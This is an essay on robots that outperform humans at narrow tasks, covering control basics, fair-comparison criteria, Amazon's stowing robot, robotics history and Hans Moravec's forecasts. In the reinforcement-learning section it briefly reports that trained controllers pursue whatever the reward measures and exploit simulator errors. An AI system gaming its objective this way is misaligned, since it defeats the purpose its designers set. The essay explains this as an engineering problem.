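# Robots that outperform humans at single tasks, and what a century of robotics progress implies

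## What it means for a robot to surpass a human

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings or its own motion and acts physically under program control. A programmed arm that welds car bodies is a robot, and so is a vacuum cleaner that steers itself around furniture, but a crane operated by a driver is not. Some robots now outdo the best humans at particular physical tasks. In 2026, humanoid robots ran the half-marathon and the 100 metres faster than the human records, and a robot arm named Ace beat ranked table tennis professionals.

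People draw large conclusions from results like these. The usual argument runs:

1. Robots already beat humans at some physical tasks.
2. Robotics improves far faster than animals evolved, perhaps millions of times faster.
3. So robots with broad physical ability should arrive within decades.

In *Rise of the Robots*, published in Scientific American in 2008, Carnegie Mellon roboticist Hans Moravec laid out a path from simple mobile machines to robots with human intellect. He expected this development to retrace the evolution of human intelligence "10 million times more rapidly" and to produce such robots by 2040. He was sure that they would outperform people at everything, including physical work. In the same article, he conceded that robotics had failed almost completely to meet the predictions of the 1950s. Does the past century of robotics support his conclusion, or only the claims that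 lead up to it?

Those claims need separate testing because each can be true without the next. A robot can beat a human even if robotics is improving slowly, since a win shows only how well the robot performs on one date. Cranes could lift more than any weightlifter long before anyone built a robot. Robotics can also improve quickly without broad ability following soon. Computing power could grow a millionfold, for example, while robot hands stayed clumsy. Fast progress helps only if it removes whatever is holding robots back, and even then one has to know how much more progress is needed.

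Many people skip the middle of the argument that leads from single-task records to general-purpose robots. The roboticist Rodney Brooks observes that when people hear a robot has performed some task, they assume it is competent in the whole area. This assumption works tolerably well for humans, since someone who plays Go at world-class level can surely manage a game on a smaller board. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) points out that most game-playing programs of the 2010s could not do so without further training, and concludes that no single game can establish human-level intelligence. The same problem arises with physical skill. The 2026 records come from narrow tasks, each with fixed rules, a known setting and a single measure of success, whereas a general-purpose robot can do many different physical tasks, including new ones, in places that nobody prepared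 for it.

Failures can also mislead. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* raises the question of when a machine's odd mistakes reveal a deep lack of competence and when they are superficial. A robot that drops a cup may be unable to grasp cups, or its camera may be badly calibrated.

### How a robot senses and moves

Actuators move a robot, as muscles move an animal. Most are electric motors with gears, but some are hydraulic or pneumatic. Some sensors measure the robot itself, such as the encoder that measures a joint's angle. Others, such as cameras, distance sensors and touch sensors, measure its surroundings.

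Feedback control connects sensor to actuator in a loop. Take one elbow joint that swings a forearm sideways, like a door, and suppose the program calls for an angle of 90 degrees. The encoder reads 60, so the error is 30 degrees. A simple controller sets the motor's torque (its twisting force) by a rule such as:

torque = 0.5 × error − 0.1 × speed

Here the error is in degrees, the speed in degrees per second and the torque in newton-metres. From a standstill the rule gives 15 newton-metres, and the forearm starts to move. A moment later the encoder reads 80 degrees and the joint is turning at 80 degrees per second. The rule now gives 5 − 8 = −3 newton-metres, so the motor is already braking before the forearm reaches 90 degrees. Without the speed term, which causes this braking, the forearm would overshoot and swing back and forth. The controller repeats the measurement and calculation hundreds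 of times a second or more, so it can correct for an outside knock as readily as for any other error.

The rule leaves an error when the same joint is turned so that it must hold up a weight. If the weight needs 2 newton-metres, the forearm settles 4 degrees short of its target, because the rule produces that torque only when the error is 4 degrees. Engineers correct this by adding a term that grows as long as the error persists, or by calculating the load beforehand.

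A degree of freedom is one independent direction in which a robot can move, usually provided by one joint. A rigid object has six, three for position and three for orientation, so an arm needs at least six joints to bring its hand to any point within reach at any angle. The human arm has seven degrees of freedom from shoulder to wrist, so a person can keep a hand flat on a table while moving the elbow. Each additional joint gives a robot more ways to reach around an obstacle, but also adds a movement for the controller to coordinate.

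A robot is autonomous when no human steers it during the task and teleoperated when a human steers it from a distance, as in bomb disposal or some surgery. The international standards body, ISO (2025), includes autonomy in its draft definition of a robot, worded as in the previous edition, ISO (2021). It classes a teleoperated arm as a "robotic device" rather than a robot. It also recognises a semi-autonomous mode, in which the program and a human determine the motion together. The distinction matters for contests because when a surgeon steering an arm outperforms a colleague who works by hand, the winner is a human with a better tool.

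Engineers can write a rule for one elbow by hand. For a running body with dozens of joints they often let a computer find the rule through reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and error against a numerical reward. The reward for a walking robot might add points for forward speed and subtract points for falls and wasted energy. In the standard formulation, which Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, set out, training looks for the controller with the highest expected value of

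r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where each r is the reward at one time step and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away weighs about 37 per cent as much as one now. The engineer chooses the reward, and training raises whatever that number happens to measure, whether or not it is what the engineer had in mind.

Trial and error on real hardware is slow and breaks things, so most of the practice takes place in simulation, where one computer can run thousands of virtual robots at once, faster than real time. Using the resulting controller on a real robot is called simulation-to-reality transfer. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulated world and the real one, from the performance gap, which is the difference between a controller's score in simulation and its score on the real robot.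 Simulators simplify friction and contact, and they treat bodies as perfectly rigid. A controller can score well by exploiting these errors and then fail on a real floor. Simulators also rarely model how a battery's voltage drops under heavy load, which reduces the torque the motors can deliver. This shortfall is worst at the limit of a robot's performance, where any attempt on a record takes place. A common remedy is to vary friction, mass and other properties at random during training, so that the real world amounts to one more variation. Aljalbout and colleagues note that the simulation need not be exact, provided the controller tolerates the differences.

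### What a fair comparison has to state

No contest between a person and a machine is fair in every respect. Canaan and colleagues list seven ways in which the two sides can differ, among them the information each receives, the actions open to each, prior practice, computing power and nerves. They argue that only an artificial system practically equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human would be level on all of them. That is too much to ask of a robot, and it would defeat the purpose of building one. What one can ask for is disclosure. Anyone who claims that a robot surpassed a human should be able to answer six questions:

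- Which human? An average adult, a trained worker, an expert or the record holder, and how many of them.
- Which measure? The best result, the average, the failure rate, the cost or the energy used.
- Whose rules? Those of the human activity, or a version that suits the machine.
- What sensing and outside help did the robot have? Cameras round the room count, and so do people who reset it.
- Who steered? Nobody, a human at a distance, or program and human together.
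- How much preparation did the setting need? A prepared setting is a workplace or course arranged so that the robot meets few surprises.

Researchers who compare robots with humans often measure the human's performance less carefully than the robot's. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, criticize machine learning for lacking an agreed method of measuring human performance. Some fields now have stricter requirements. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI tests in chemistry and biology, requires the number of human participants and their qualifications, because the word "expert" alone doesn't tell outsiders how qualified the participants were. The word is just as vague when robots are compared with athletes or surgeons.

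Even "success" needs to be defined in advance. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) describe how three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink and then tip the cup over on the table. Two called it a failure and the third a success. In another test, two robot arms had to flip a pancake and serve it on a plate. One controller flipped the pancake in all 23 attempts but completed the whole task in only 4, so its success rate was 100 per cent if the task ended with the flip and 17 per cent if it ended with serving. Energy use is even harder to compare, because it is difficult to separate the energy a human body uses for a task from the energy it uses to stay alive.

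Canaan and colleagues say the rules should preserve "the essence of the game", a test they borrow from Peter Stone's group, which works on robot football. In a match between robots and people, robots should not run much faster than humans can, and they should communicate only by sounds that humans can hear. In a race, though, speed is the essence, so capping it would make the race pointless. An advantage that spoils a game may also be what a factory wants to buy. Whether an advantage is unfair therefore depends on what the winner claims afterwards.

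Preparation is the easiest condition to overlook, since a change that no person would notice can ruin a robot's performance. Kress-Gazit and colleagues had two robot arms fold a T-shirt from a set of carefully matched starting positions, and one controller succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts, or 65 per cent. After the laboratory's furniture and equipment were moved, the same controller failed all eight attempts from the same starting positions. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because if the success rate were still 65 per cent, the chance of eight straight failures would be about 1 in 4,400.

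### One warehouse task, several verdicts

Stocking shelves in Amazon's warehouses shows how much the choice of measure matters. More than 14 billion times a year, workers put items by hand into fabric shelving units whose compartments have elastic bands across the front. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot for this job. It has a six-joint arm on a frame that adds two directions of motion, a gripper with small conveyor belts in its jaws, a thin metal plank that pushes stored items aside to make room, and a separate manipulator that pulls the bands open. The robot works autonomously, but only after a person has checked each item, removed unsuitable ones such as liquids and put the rest on a conveyor. One person feeds three robot cells.

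| Measure | Human | Robot | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average items per hour, March 2025 | 243 | 224 | Human, by 8% |
| Items per hour in a separate test of one cell | No human took part | 308 to 326 | Robot, if 243 is a fair yardstick |
| Speed at rearranging items inside a compartment | Faster | Slower | Human |
| Items per hour for each person at the station | 243 | About 672 | Robot |
| Range of items | Includes those the robot cannot take | 80% (design goal) | Human |
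| Attempts that end in a defect | No figure | 4.8% | Unknown |

The first row is the most careful comparison, because Hudson and colleagues took their human figures from the same warehouse floor in the same month. The second row shows higher rates, but its lower figure, 308, came from the same planning method that averaged 224 in routine work. Stoppages, fuller shelves or a different mix of goods could each explain the difference, and a human stower might also do far better than 243 in a good hour.

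The figure of 672 is the output of three cells, at 224 items each, credited to the one person who feeds them. It doesn't count the people who repair the machines or pick up what they drop, or the items that go back to human stowers because the robots cannot take them. Longer working hours would widen the robot's lead. The design calls for more than 20 hours a day, and a cell that met this goal at the March rate would place about 4,500 items a day, against roughly 1,900 for a person on an eight-hour shift.

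The robot makes up for slower handling by doing several things at once. While the arm grasps an item, the other manipulator opens the bands, whereas a human uses one hand for the bands and the stored goods and the other for the new item. People's speed also varies more. They are quick with small items, slow with large ones, and slower again when they have to crouch or climb a step ladder. Hudson and colleagues estimate that leaving only the top rows to robots would raise the human rate by 4.5 per cent, so the best arrangement may be to divide the work between robots and people.

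The results include no defect rate for the human stowers, so the robot can't be compared with them on this measure. Of the robot's 100,000 attempts, 85,859 succeeded and 9,311 ended with the item still in the gripper, ready for another try. The remaining 4,830 were defects. Most of these were items that fell to the floor, and 244 involved damage. The defect rate may be the figure that matters most to the business, because an unproductive attempt only wastes time, while a dropped or damaged item needs a person to deal with it.

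## The 1920s to the 1970s: factory arms and the first mobile robots

The word "robot" is older than any machine that fits its modern definition. The Czech writer Karel Čapek introduced it in his play *R.U.R.* in 1920. *Going Through The Motions* (Smith, 2018) recounts that he borrowed it from his brother Josef. The word comes from *robota*, Czech for forced labour. The play's robots are artificial workers made of flesh, not metal, who can do any work humans do and eventually wipe humans out. Čapek had imagined general-purpose robots decades before anyone could build a robot that did even one factory job.

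Showmen soon took up the word. In 1928 a tin man named Eric, with the letters R.U.R. on its chest, opened a model engineering exhibition in London. It stood up, bowed and gave a four-minute speech, but two people operated it, its voice came in by radio and it couldn't walk. The American firm Westinghouse had built a more useful but less human-looking machine, Televox, in 1926. It was a set of relays connected to a telephone line. A caller sounded notes of particular pitches, and circuits tuned to those pitches opened or closed switches, so a power company could operate an unstaffed substation from a distance. Westinghouse added a cut-out human figure for publicity.

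Elektro, a robot Westinghouse exhibited at the 1939 New York World's Fair, stood 2.1 metres tall and weighed 120 kilograms. It walked on spoken command, moved its head and arms, smoked cigarettes and blew up balloons. It spoke about 700 words using a record player, and its photoelectric cells distinguished red light from green. Its circuits responded to the number and spacing of the sounds in a command, so nonsense syllables with the same rhythm would also have worked.

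### Walter's tortoises

William Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, built two much smaller machines in 1948 and 1949 that did react to their surroundings. He made Elmer and Elsie, which he called tortoises, partly from war-surplus parts and old alarm clocks. Each had three wheels, a photocell, a touch switch, two vacuum tubes and two motors under a plastic shell. One motor drove the front wheel and the other turned the steering column. The photocell was mounted on the same column, so it always pointed the same way as the front wheel.

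The two tubes amplified the photocell's signal, and relays set the motors according to its strength:

| Condition | Drive motor | Steering motor | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little light | Half speed | Full speed | Moves in loops while the photocell sweeps the room |
| Moderate light | Full speed | Off | Heads for the light |
| Very bright light | Full speed | Half speed | Veers away |
| Shell touches something | Alternates between full and half | Alternates between half and full | Pushes and turns until free |

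In the last case the touch switch fed the amplifier's output back into its input. The amplifier then oscillated between two states and no longer responded to light. A tortoise would approach a lamp, veer off when it came too close, and loop back. As its battery ran down, the amplifier became less sensitive and bright lamps stopped repelling it. Walter put such a lamp inside a hutch with charging contacts, so that a tortoise with a weak battery tended to drive in and recharge.

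The tortoises could get around furniture and visitors' feet without a map or memory because almost any path would do. A factory machine has to bring its hand to the same spot repeatedly, and the first robot put to work in a factory did this without using light or touch.

### Unimate

The American inventor George Devol applied for a patent on a programmable arm in 1954. He and the businessman Joseph Engelberger founded a company, Unimation, to make it. Most accounts date the first installation to 1961, at a General Motors plant near Trenton, New Jersey. According to Assembly Magazine, the arm, called Unimate, took red-hot door handles, gearshift knobs and other castings and dropped them into cooling liquid. The line then carried the parts to people, who trimmed and buffed them by hand.

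Hydraulic pressure moved Unimate's five joints. To program it, a worker moved the arm to each position in the job in turn and recorded the encoder reading of every joint on a magnetic drum. During playback, the controller compared the stored readings with the current ones and opened hydraulic valves until each joint matched. This is the same feedback loop as in the elbow described earlier, with a recorded number as the target. The drum had room for 200 positions, or 1,000 joint readings. The only other information available to the controller about the job was the state of the gripper and a few signals from neighbouring machines.

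The arm therefore depended on its encoders. *story of robotics innovation* (2010), an account from inside Unimation, says that fast enough optical encoders did not exist in 1956 and that the company had perfected its own by 1965. These encoders used Gray code, a way of writing numbers in which neighbouring values differ in only one binary digit. In ordinary binary, going from 3 to 4 changes 011 to 100. If a sensor reads the disc when only some digits have switched, it may report any number from 0 to 7. In Gray code the same step goes from 010 to 110, so the reading is off by at most one step.

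The first Unimate weighed 4,000 pounds (1.8 tonnes), cost $25,000 and took about an hour to program. Its precision is harder to establish. Because a worker had taught the arm each position, it needed good repeatability, meaning how closely an arm returns to a position it has been in before. Its accuracy, meaning how closely it reaches a point given as coordinates, could be poor without spoiling the job. The Computer History Museum states that Unimation's hydraulic arms were eventually accurate to 0.0001 inch, or about 2.5 thousandths of a millimetre, which is difficult to believe of a machine this size. One metre of steel grows by about 12 thousandths of a millimetre for each degree of warming, roughly five times the claimed error, and the first Unimate stood beside a die-casting press. The job didn't require such precision either, since an error of a millimetre hardly matters when dropping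 a door handle into a tank.

Unimate still exceeded several human limits. It didn't tire, and it could grip metal too hot to touch, in fumes that could poison a worker and beside machinery that could take off a limb. The catalogue entry for a 1967 film clip, WPA Film Library's *Robot*, credits the arm with freeing ten men for better work but gives no basis for the number.

The arm did all this without sensing its surroundings. If a casting stuck in the mould, the gripper would close on nothing and the arm would still move to the tank, unless an engineer had fitted a switch to detect the fault.

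### Shakey and the Stanford Cart

From 1966 to 1972, researchers at the Stanford Research Institute (now SRI) in California worked on a robot, nicknamed Shakey, that was meant to sense its surroundings. The wheeled vehicle had a television camera, an optical range-finder and wire "cat whiskers" that registered bumps. Radio links connected it to a large computer. According to *Shakey The Robot* (Nilsson, 1984), it had a limited ability to perceive its environment, and it could plan, find routes and rearrange simple objects.

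Shakey's planning program, STRIPS, turned a task into a sequence of preprogrammed actions (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972). The program kept a list of statements about the world, such as "box 1 is in room A". For each action, it also listed which statements had to be true beforehand and which the action would make true or false. To get box 1 into room B, for example, the robot could push it through the door, but it first had to be next to the box, which could mean entering room A. STRIPS worked through such requirements until it had a sequence whose first action the robot could take immediately. In a well-known 1969 test, the researchers told Shakey to push a box off a platform. The robot had no arm and could not climb, so it had to push a ramp against the platform and drive up it.

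Fikes and colleagues remarked that tasks like these can require quite complex planning and execution, though people commonly think they take little skill. Roboticists later used the name Moravec's paradox for the broader observation that calculation and formal reasoning proved easier for machines than perception and movement. SRI made perception as easy as it could by using even lighting and large, plain blocks whose edges stood out in the camera's picture.

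The Stanford Cart was a four-wheeled vehicle that had to deal with obstacles such as chairs. Mechanical engineers at Stanford built it in the early 1960s to study how someone on Earth might steer a vehicle on the Moon, and they delayed the driver's commands by two and a half seconds to simulate the distance. The university's AI laboratory later took it over. Moravec (1980) reports in *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* that one of the laboratory's early programs followed a white line and "worked occasionally". After a later rebuild, the Cart moved in the opposite direction to its command one time in three.

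Moravec took on the Cart as a graduate student. He first tried to have it work out distances from how objects shifted in the picture as it rolled forward. It miscalculated its own movement in about 10 to 20 per cent of steps. At 10 per cent, the chance of completing 20 steps without an error is 12 per cent (0.9²⁰), and at 20 per cent it is about 1 per cent. Moravec got the idea for a remedy from lizards he kept in a terrarium, which would fix one eye on a fly and sway their heads from side to side before pouncing. He mounted the camera on a track so that it could slide sideways while the Cart stood still.

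The finished program repeated a cycle of sensing, modelling, planning and moving, which Moravec (1983), in *The Stanford Cart and The CMU Rover*, sets out in detail. At each stop the camera slid along its 52-centimetre track and took nine pictures. The program picked about 30 distinctive patches from the middle picture, preferably corners with strong contrast, and searched for the same patches in the other eight. Near objects shift more between pictures than distant ones, by the rule:

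distance = focal length × camera movement ÷ shift in the image

Over the full 52 centimetres, a patch that shifts by a tenth of the focal length is 5.2 metres away, and one that shifts by a twentieth is 10.4 metres away. The program estimated the distance from each of the 36 possible pairs of the nine pictures. Estimates from correct matches agreed, while those from wrong matches were widely scattered. Two or three correct matches out of eight were usually enough.

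The program needed the Cart's position to put these patches on a map, but even a careful simulation of the motors predicted a move only to within about 20 per cent. Two fixed objects stay the same distance apart however the Cart moves, so the program compared the distances between patches before and after the move and discarded the patches that were inconsistent with the rest. It then calculated the Cart's movement from the 10 to 20 patches that usually remained. The map represented an obstacle as a cluster of spheres, each as large as the uncertainty about its position.

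To plan a route, the program flattened the spheres into circles on the floor and treated the Cart, which was 1 metre square, as a circle 3 metres across. It then looked for the shortest path around the obstacles to the goal, shaped like a string pulled tight around them. The Cart drove about three-quarters of a metre along this path and stopped, and the cycle began again.

Each cycle took 10 to 15 minutes on a mainframe computer. A 15-minute cycle consisted of about five minutes capturing usable pictures, five finding and matching patches, and five producing the map, the plan and a graphic record of both, so driving faster would have saved almost no time.

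On its best-known run, in 1979, the Cart crossed a room with chairs in it in about five hours without human help. Moravec puts the length of such courses at about 20 metres, so the Cart averaged about 4 metres an hour. A person walks 20 metres in about 15 seconds, less than a thousandth of the time. In the first long indoor run that Moravec filmed, by his account, the Cart steered round a chair, a cardboard icosahedron (a solid with 20 faces) and a cardboard tree, but after about 16 metres it came to a cluttered wall and backed up several times, looking for a way past.

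The program failed in ways a person would not. It never missed a chair in front of the Cart, but it missed a tree or a rock made of clean white cardboard about half the time. It could usually track five to ten patches on a chair, which has many corners and contrasts, but found nothing to match on a blank cardboard face. The Cart moved so slowly that, outdoors, shadows shifted by up to half a metre between stops, and the program tracked them because it tended to pick sharp edges. Its estimate of the Cart's position drifted until the map showed the same obstacles in two places, making an open path appear blocked. Moravec restarted the program to clear the map, and the Cart ran into the icosahedron.

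He later found that modest changes to the program would have prevented most of this. In every collision, the nine-picture scan had correctly located a few patches on the obstacle, but the program had then discarded them because it could not match them after the next move. When he reran the program on the pictures from the outdoor run, with the predicted movement included in the check, nearly all the position errors disappeared. The Cart's worst mistakes were therefore partly software faults, but even a correct program would have been slow because it had to process all those pictures.

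### Speed and precision in prepared settings

Factory engineers kept to Unimate's method and refined it. One common type of arm, the SCARA, has main joints that swing horizontally, which suits it to placing parts from above. Its standard test is to move 1 inch up, 12 inches across and 1 inch down, and then return. A sales manager at the robot maker DENSO told Assembly Magazine that this might have taken 2 seconds twenty years earlier, while newer arms took 0.29 seconds, with an accuracy of 20 thousandths of a millimetre.

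Engineer on Disk's *Other Industrial Robots* lists a similar repeatability for an older Seiko arm, plus or minus 0.025 millimetres. That figure applies only in a prepared setting, with constant temperature, load and speed. Makers of today's small six-joint arms typically quote between 0.01 and 0.03 millimetres. A human hair is about 0.07 millimetres thick.

Manufacturers rate the fastest circuit-board assembly machines at more than 100,000 components an hour under ideal conditions, or about 28 a second. A person with tweezers who placed one every five seconds would place 720 an hour. The machines reach such rates by using many suction nozzles at once. The components arrive in tapes at fixed spacing, a clamp holds the board, and printed marks show exactly where it lies. The machines' cameras only have to measure how far a component of known shape has slipped or turned on its nozzle, which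 is far easier than working out what is in a room.

The Rubik's cube is a smaller example of the same pattern. In 2014 the chip designer Arm announced that a robot called Cubestormer 3 had solved one in 3.253 seconds, beating the same team's earlier time of 5.27 seconds. In June 2023 Max Park solved one in 3.13 seconds, which would have beaten Cubestormer 3, but by then other robots were already much faster. IET's *Mitsubishi robot sets Guinness World Record for solving Rubik’s Cube* gives a time of 0.38 seconds for a machine from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2018, and 0.305 seconds for the Mitsubishi Electric robot that later beat it. On 21 April 2025 a machine built by students at Purdue University in Indiana set a record of 0.103 seconds, about 30 times as fast as Park.

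The Purdue machine combined machine vision, custom algorithms and industrial hardware, SciTechDaily reports. According to DOGOnews, a custom 3D-printed case held the cube in place while six motors turned its sides. Once the cameras have read the coloured squares, the computer has the cube's full state. Mathematicians have proved that no position needs more than 20 turns, so the computer can work out the whole solution before the first turn. Twenty turns in 0.103 seconds leaves about 5 milliseconds for each. A human competitor may study the cube for up to 15 seconds before the clock starts, but then has to pick it up, turn it by hand and put it down again. These differences are far too small to explain the robot's lead, though that lead applies only to turning a cube that someone has already mounted in a case.

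Most robots at work today are descendants of Unimate. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026) counted 5 million industrial robots in operation worldwide in 2025, 9 per cent more than the year before. Factories installed over 600,000 that year, up from 542,000 in 2024. The 2024 figure was already more than double that of ten years earlier, according to IFR's *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025). China alone has around 2 million industrial robots, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). IFR counts a machine as an industrial robot if it is a "reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator" with at least three axes. "Multipurpose" means that engineers can set the same arm to weld this year and stack boxes the next, not that the arm can cope with a task or a place that nobody has prepared. The 5 million robots are therefore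 evidence of demand for narrow tasks done well.

Without preparation, a part may lie anywhere on a table, and a robot has to find it, choose a grip, plan a path and check the result every time. A fixture that holds the part in one place lets an engineer settle all of that once, before production starts. The robot can also move faster, because it needs less room for error. The Cart's program tripled the vehicle's width in its plans to allow for uncertainty about where everything was, whereas a factory arm behind a fence can swing at full speed within millimetres of a machine that never moves. Reliability matters too, because small risks add up even faster in a factory than they did for the Cart. An arm that repeats a job every 10 seconds does it 2,880 times in an eight-hour shift, so at 99 per cent reliability it would fail about 29 times.

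In a prepared setting with the uncertainty removed, performance depends on speed, force, precision and endurance, and motors have the advantage over muscles. People are good at coping with surprises, but that skill doesn't help them there.

People still have to do the preparation, though. In Amazon's warehouse, a person checks every item before it reaches the stowing robot. At General Motors, people kept trimming and buffing the castings that Unimate had cooled, probably because the rough edges differed from one piece to the next.

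## 1976 to 1999: the comparison with biological evolution

Moravec's program took minutes to process each picture from the Stanford Cart, and he came to suspect that better programming would not be enough. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), he argued that the computers in AI laboratories were 100,000 to a million times too slow to match the human nervous system at the things people do most naturally, such as seeing. Over the next 25 years he developed this suspicion into a forecast that robots would retrace the evolution of intelligence 10 million times as fast and match people by 2040.

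His first estimate came from vision. He assumed that the eye delivers ten images a second, each of about a million points, and that the brain applies a thousand simple operations to each image, such as picking out edges. That makes 10,000 operations a second. The PDP-10, the usual computer in AI laboratories, needed 160 seconds for one such operation, so he put human vision ahead by a factor of 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million. He expected computing to become a thousand times cheaper within ten years, so that a million dollars would buy the equivalent of a human brain. That didn't happen, and Moravec (1998) estimated in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that supercomputers costing tens of millions of dollars still fell short by a factor of up to a hundred.

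### From the retina to the whole brain

By then he had a more careful estimate, which started from the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand the retina unusually well, and robot vision programs do some of the same work. The version in Scientific American, whose figures date from 1999, runs as follows:

1. The retina reports on about a million small regions of the image, each through its own fibre in the optic nerve.
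2. Each region detects an edge or a movement about 10 times a second, which makes 10 million detections a second in all.
3. An efficient program needs at least 100 instructions for one detection, so a computer doing the retina's job must execute a billion instructions a second. That is 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).
4. The retina's processing circuitry weighs about 0.02 grams and the whole brain about 1,500 grams, which is 75,000 times as much.
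5. Multiplying 1,000 MIPS by 75,000 gives 75 million MIPS, which Moravec rounds up to 100 million.

The first three steps compare two ways of doing the same job. The fourth assumes that a gram of any brain tissue does as much computing as a gram of retina. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, calls this "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges". The result is an estimate of the computing power that efficient programs would need to do the brain's work, not of the power needed to simulate its cells. Dividing 100 million MIPS among 100 billion neurons gives each one 1,000 instructions a second, which Moravec thought was probably too few to simulate a neuron.

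The estimate depends heavily on the scaling factor. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) started from the same 1,000 MIPS for the retina but multiplied it by only 10,000, giving 10 million MIPS. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, 1998), which appeared in the same journal as the 1998 paper, Anders Sandberg preferred to count neurons. The retina has about 100 million neurons and the brain, by his figures, has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many, which would lower the estimate to between 1 million and 10 million MIPS. Sandberg concluded that Moravec's number was too small, but his own ratio implies that it was too large. He also counted the signals that pass between groups of neurons in the cortex and got 10 billion MIPS.

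Moravec replied that mass is the better guide. Two small neurons are about as much of a burden to an animal as one neuron twice their size, so he expected evolution to maximize computing per gram rather than per cell. He admitted that the retina is not typical of the brain, so an estimate based on it could be too high or too low. The retina has to be thin and transparent, which may have led evolution to pack its circuits more tightly than those elsewhere in the brain, or may have ruled out better designs.

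Moravec cross-checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against one case, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions for each position, so at chess Deep Blue was equivalent to an ordinary computer of about 3 million MIPS. That is a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and if Deep Blue had needed ten times the power, an efficiency of one third might have seemed just as plausible.

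The estimates in this exchange run from 1 million to 10 billion MIPS. With computing power doubling every year, a factor of 10,000 takes only about 13 years to make up. The forecast therefore depends less on which estimate is right than on whether the growth continues and whether computing power is what robots lack.

### Ten million times as fast

Moravec's ratio compares two doubling times. In an essay on Edge, a website where scientists write for general readers, he wrote that the mass of the largest nervous systems doubled about every 15 million years, from a fraction of a microgram half a billion years ago to several kilograms now. In Scientific American, he wrote that computing power for a given price doubled every two years until the 1980s, every 18 months during that decade and every year in the 1990s. Dividing 15 million years by 18 months gives 10 million, while the two-year figure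 gives 7.5 million and the one-year figure gives 15 million.

Moravec's figures for biological evolution are at least consistent. He dates the Cambrian explosion, when many animal groups first appeared, to about 550 million years ago. That leaves time for 37 doublings, or growth by a factor of about 10¹¹. An animal lineage that ended with a 5-kilogram nervous system would have begun with one of about 0.05 micrograms. Starting 500 million years ago instead gives 33 doublings and a starting weight of about half a microgram. Both results match his figure of a fraction of a microgram. But you can calculate an average doubling time from any two weights and the time between them, even if the growth wasn't steady.

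A second version of the comparison, in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, shows how steady it was. Here Moravec matches neurons with bits of computer memory:

| Million years ago | Nervous systems | Year | Memory of common large computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 570 | A few hundred neurons (wormlike animals) | 1940 | A few hundred bits |
| 470 | 100,000 (first vertebrates) | 1955 | 100,000 bits |
| 370 | A few million (amphibians) | 1965 | Millions of bits |
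| 220 | Several hundred million (small mammals), several billion (large dinosaurs) | 1985 | 100 million bits |
| Under 65 | Several billion (early primates) | 1995 | Several billion bits |
| 30 | 20 billion (apes) | 2000 | Tens of billions of bits |

A decade of computing corresponds roughly to 100 million years of evolution, which again gives a ratio of 10 million. Moravec acknowledges that equating one neuron with one bit is arbitrary, but a different conversion would leave the ratio unchanged. The dinosaurs are a bigger problem, because he set out to compare the largest nervous systems of each period, which would put them beside the computers of 1995, not those of 1985. By his account, the largest brains then grew only slowly until the dinosaurs died out some 150 million years later.

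Neither version measures what robots do. Moravec himself supplies the clearest evidence that computing power can grow without robots improving. General computing power grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to a typical AI or robotics program stayed at about 1 MIPS. Research groups had less money for each computer, so they bought cheaper machines instead of more powerful ones.

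He used this stall to defend his forecast, arguing that robots running on 1 MIPS could be expected to improve very little. Computing power began to double every year after 1990, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and robots that could map and navigate offices soon appeared. The timing supports him, though robots in that decade also benefited from better sensors and thirty years of accumulated methods.

### Why arithmetic was easy and blocks were hard

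Computers that lacked the power to see could already beat people at arithmetic and play strong chess. Moravec recalls the shock of the early 1970s, when AI laboratories attached cameras and arms to their computers. Reasoning programs did about as well as first-year university students, but the best robot-control programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, often failed completely, and did worse than a six-month-old child. By 1991 his university had two desk-sized computers that ranked among the world's top 100 chess players. They needed someone to type in the moves, and robotics could have added only a complex, unreliable machine for moving the pieces.

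Moravec's paradox, as he put it, is that "reasoning is much easier than perceiving and acting" for machines. He explained it by evolution. Human ancestors depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain became efficient at both. People don't notice these skills because everyone has them, as do most animals. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and the brain does it badly. William Shanks spent several years calculating 707 digits of pi by hand, finishing in 1873, and every digit after the 527th was wrong. In 1989, a computer being tested calculated more than a billion digits. Moravec estimated that an average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal at chess and at proving theorems, and a million times less capable at perception and movement.

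The evolutionary explanation accounts well for people's surprise. It is weaker evidence that perception and movement are hard for any machine, because a long evolutionary history shows only that animals have become good at something. Hearts evolved before hands, yet engineers found pumps much easier to build than hands. Factory arms also needed very little computing to outperform people in prepared settings, so the paradox applies mainly to work in unprepared ones.

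### Four generations of robots

Moravec expected robots to acquire abilities in roughly the order that animals had. In 1991 he gave each generation a decade, and by 1999 he had given each a computing power:

| Generation | Comparable animal | MIPS | Decade | How it copes with a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Lizard | 5,000 | 2000–2010 | Follows a program written for that task |
| Second | Mouse | 100,000 | 2010–2020 | Learns from success and failure |
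| Third | Monkey | 5 million | 2020–2030 | Rehearses in a simulation first |
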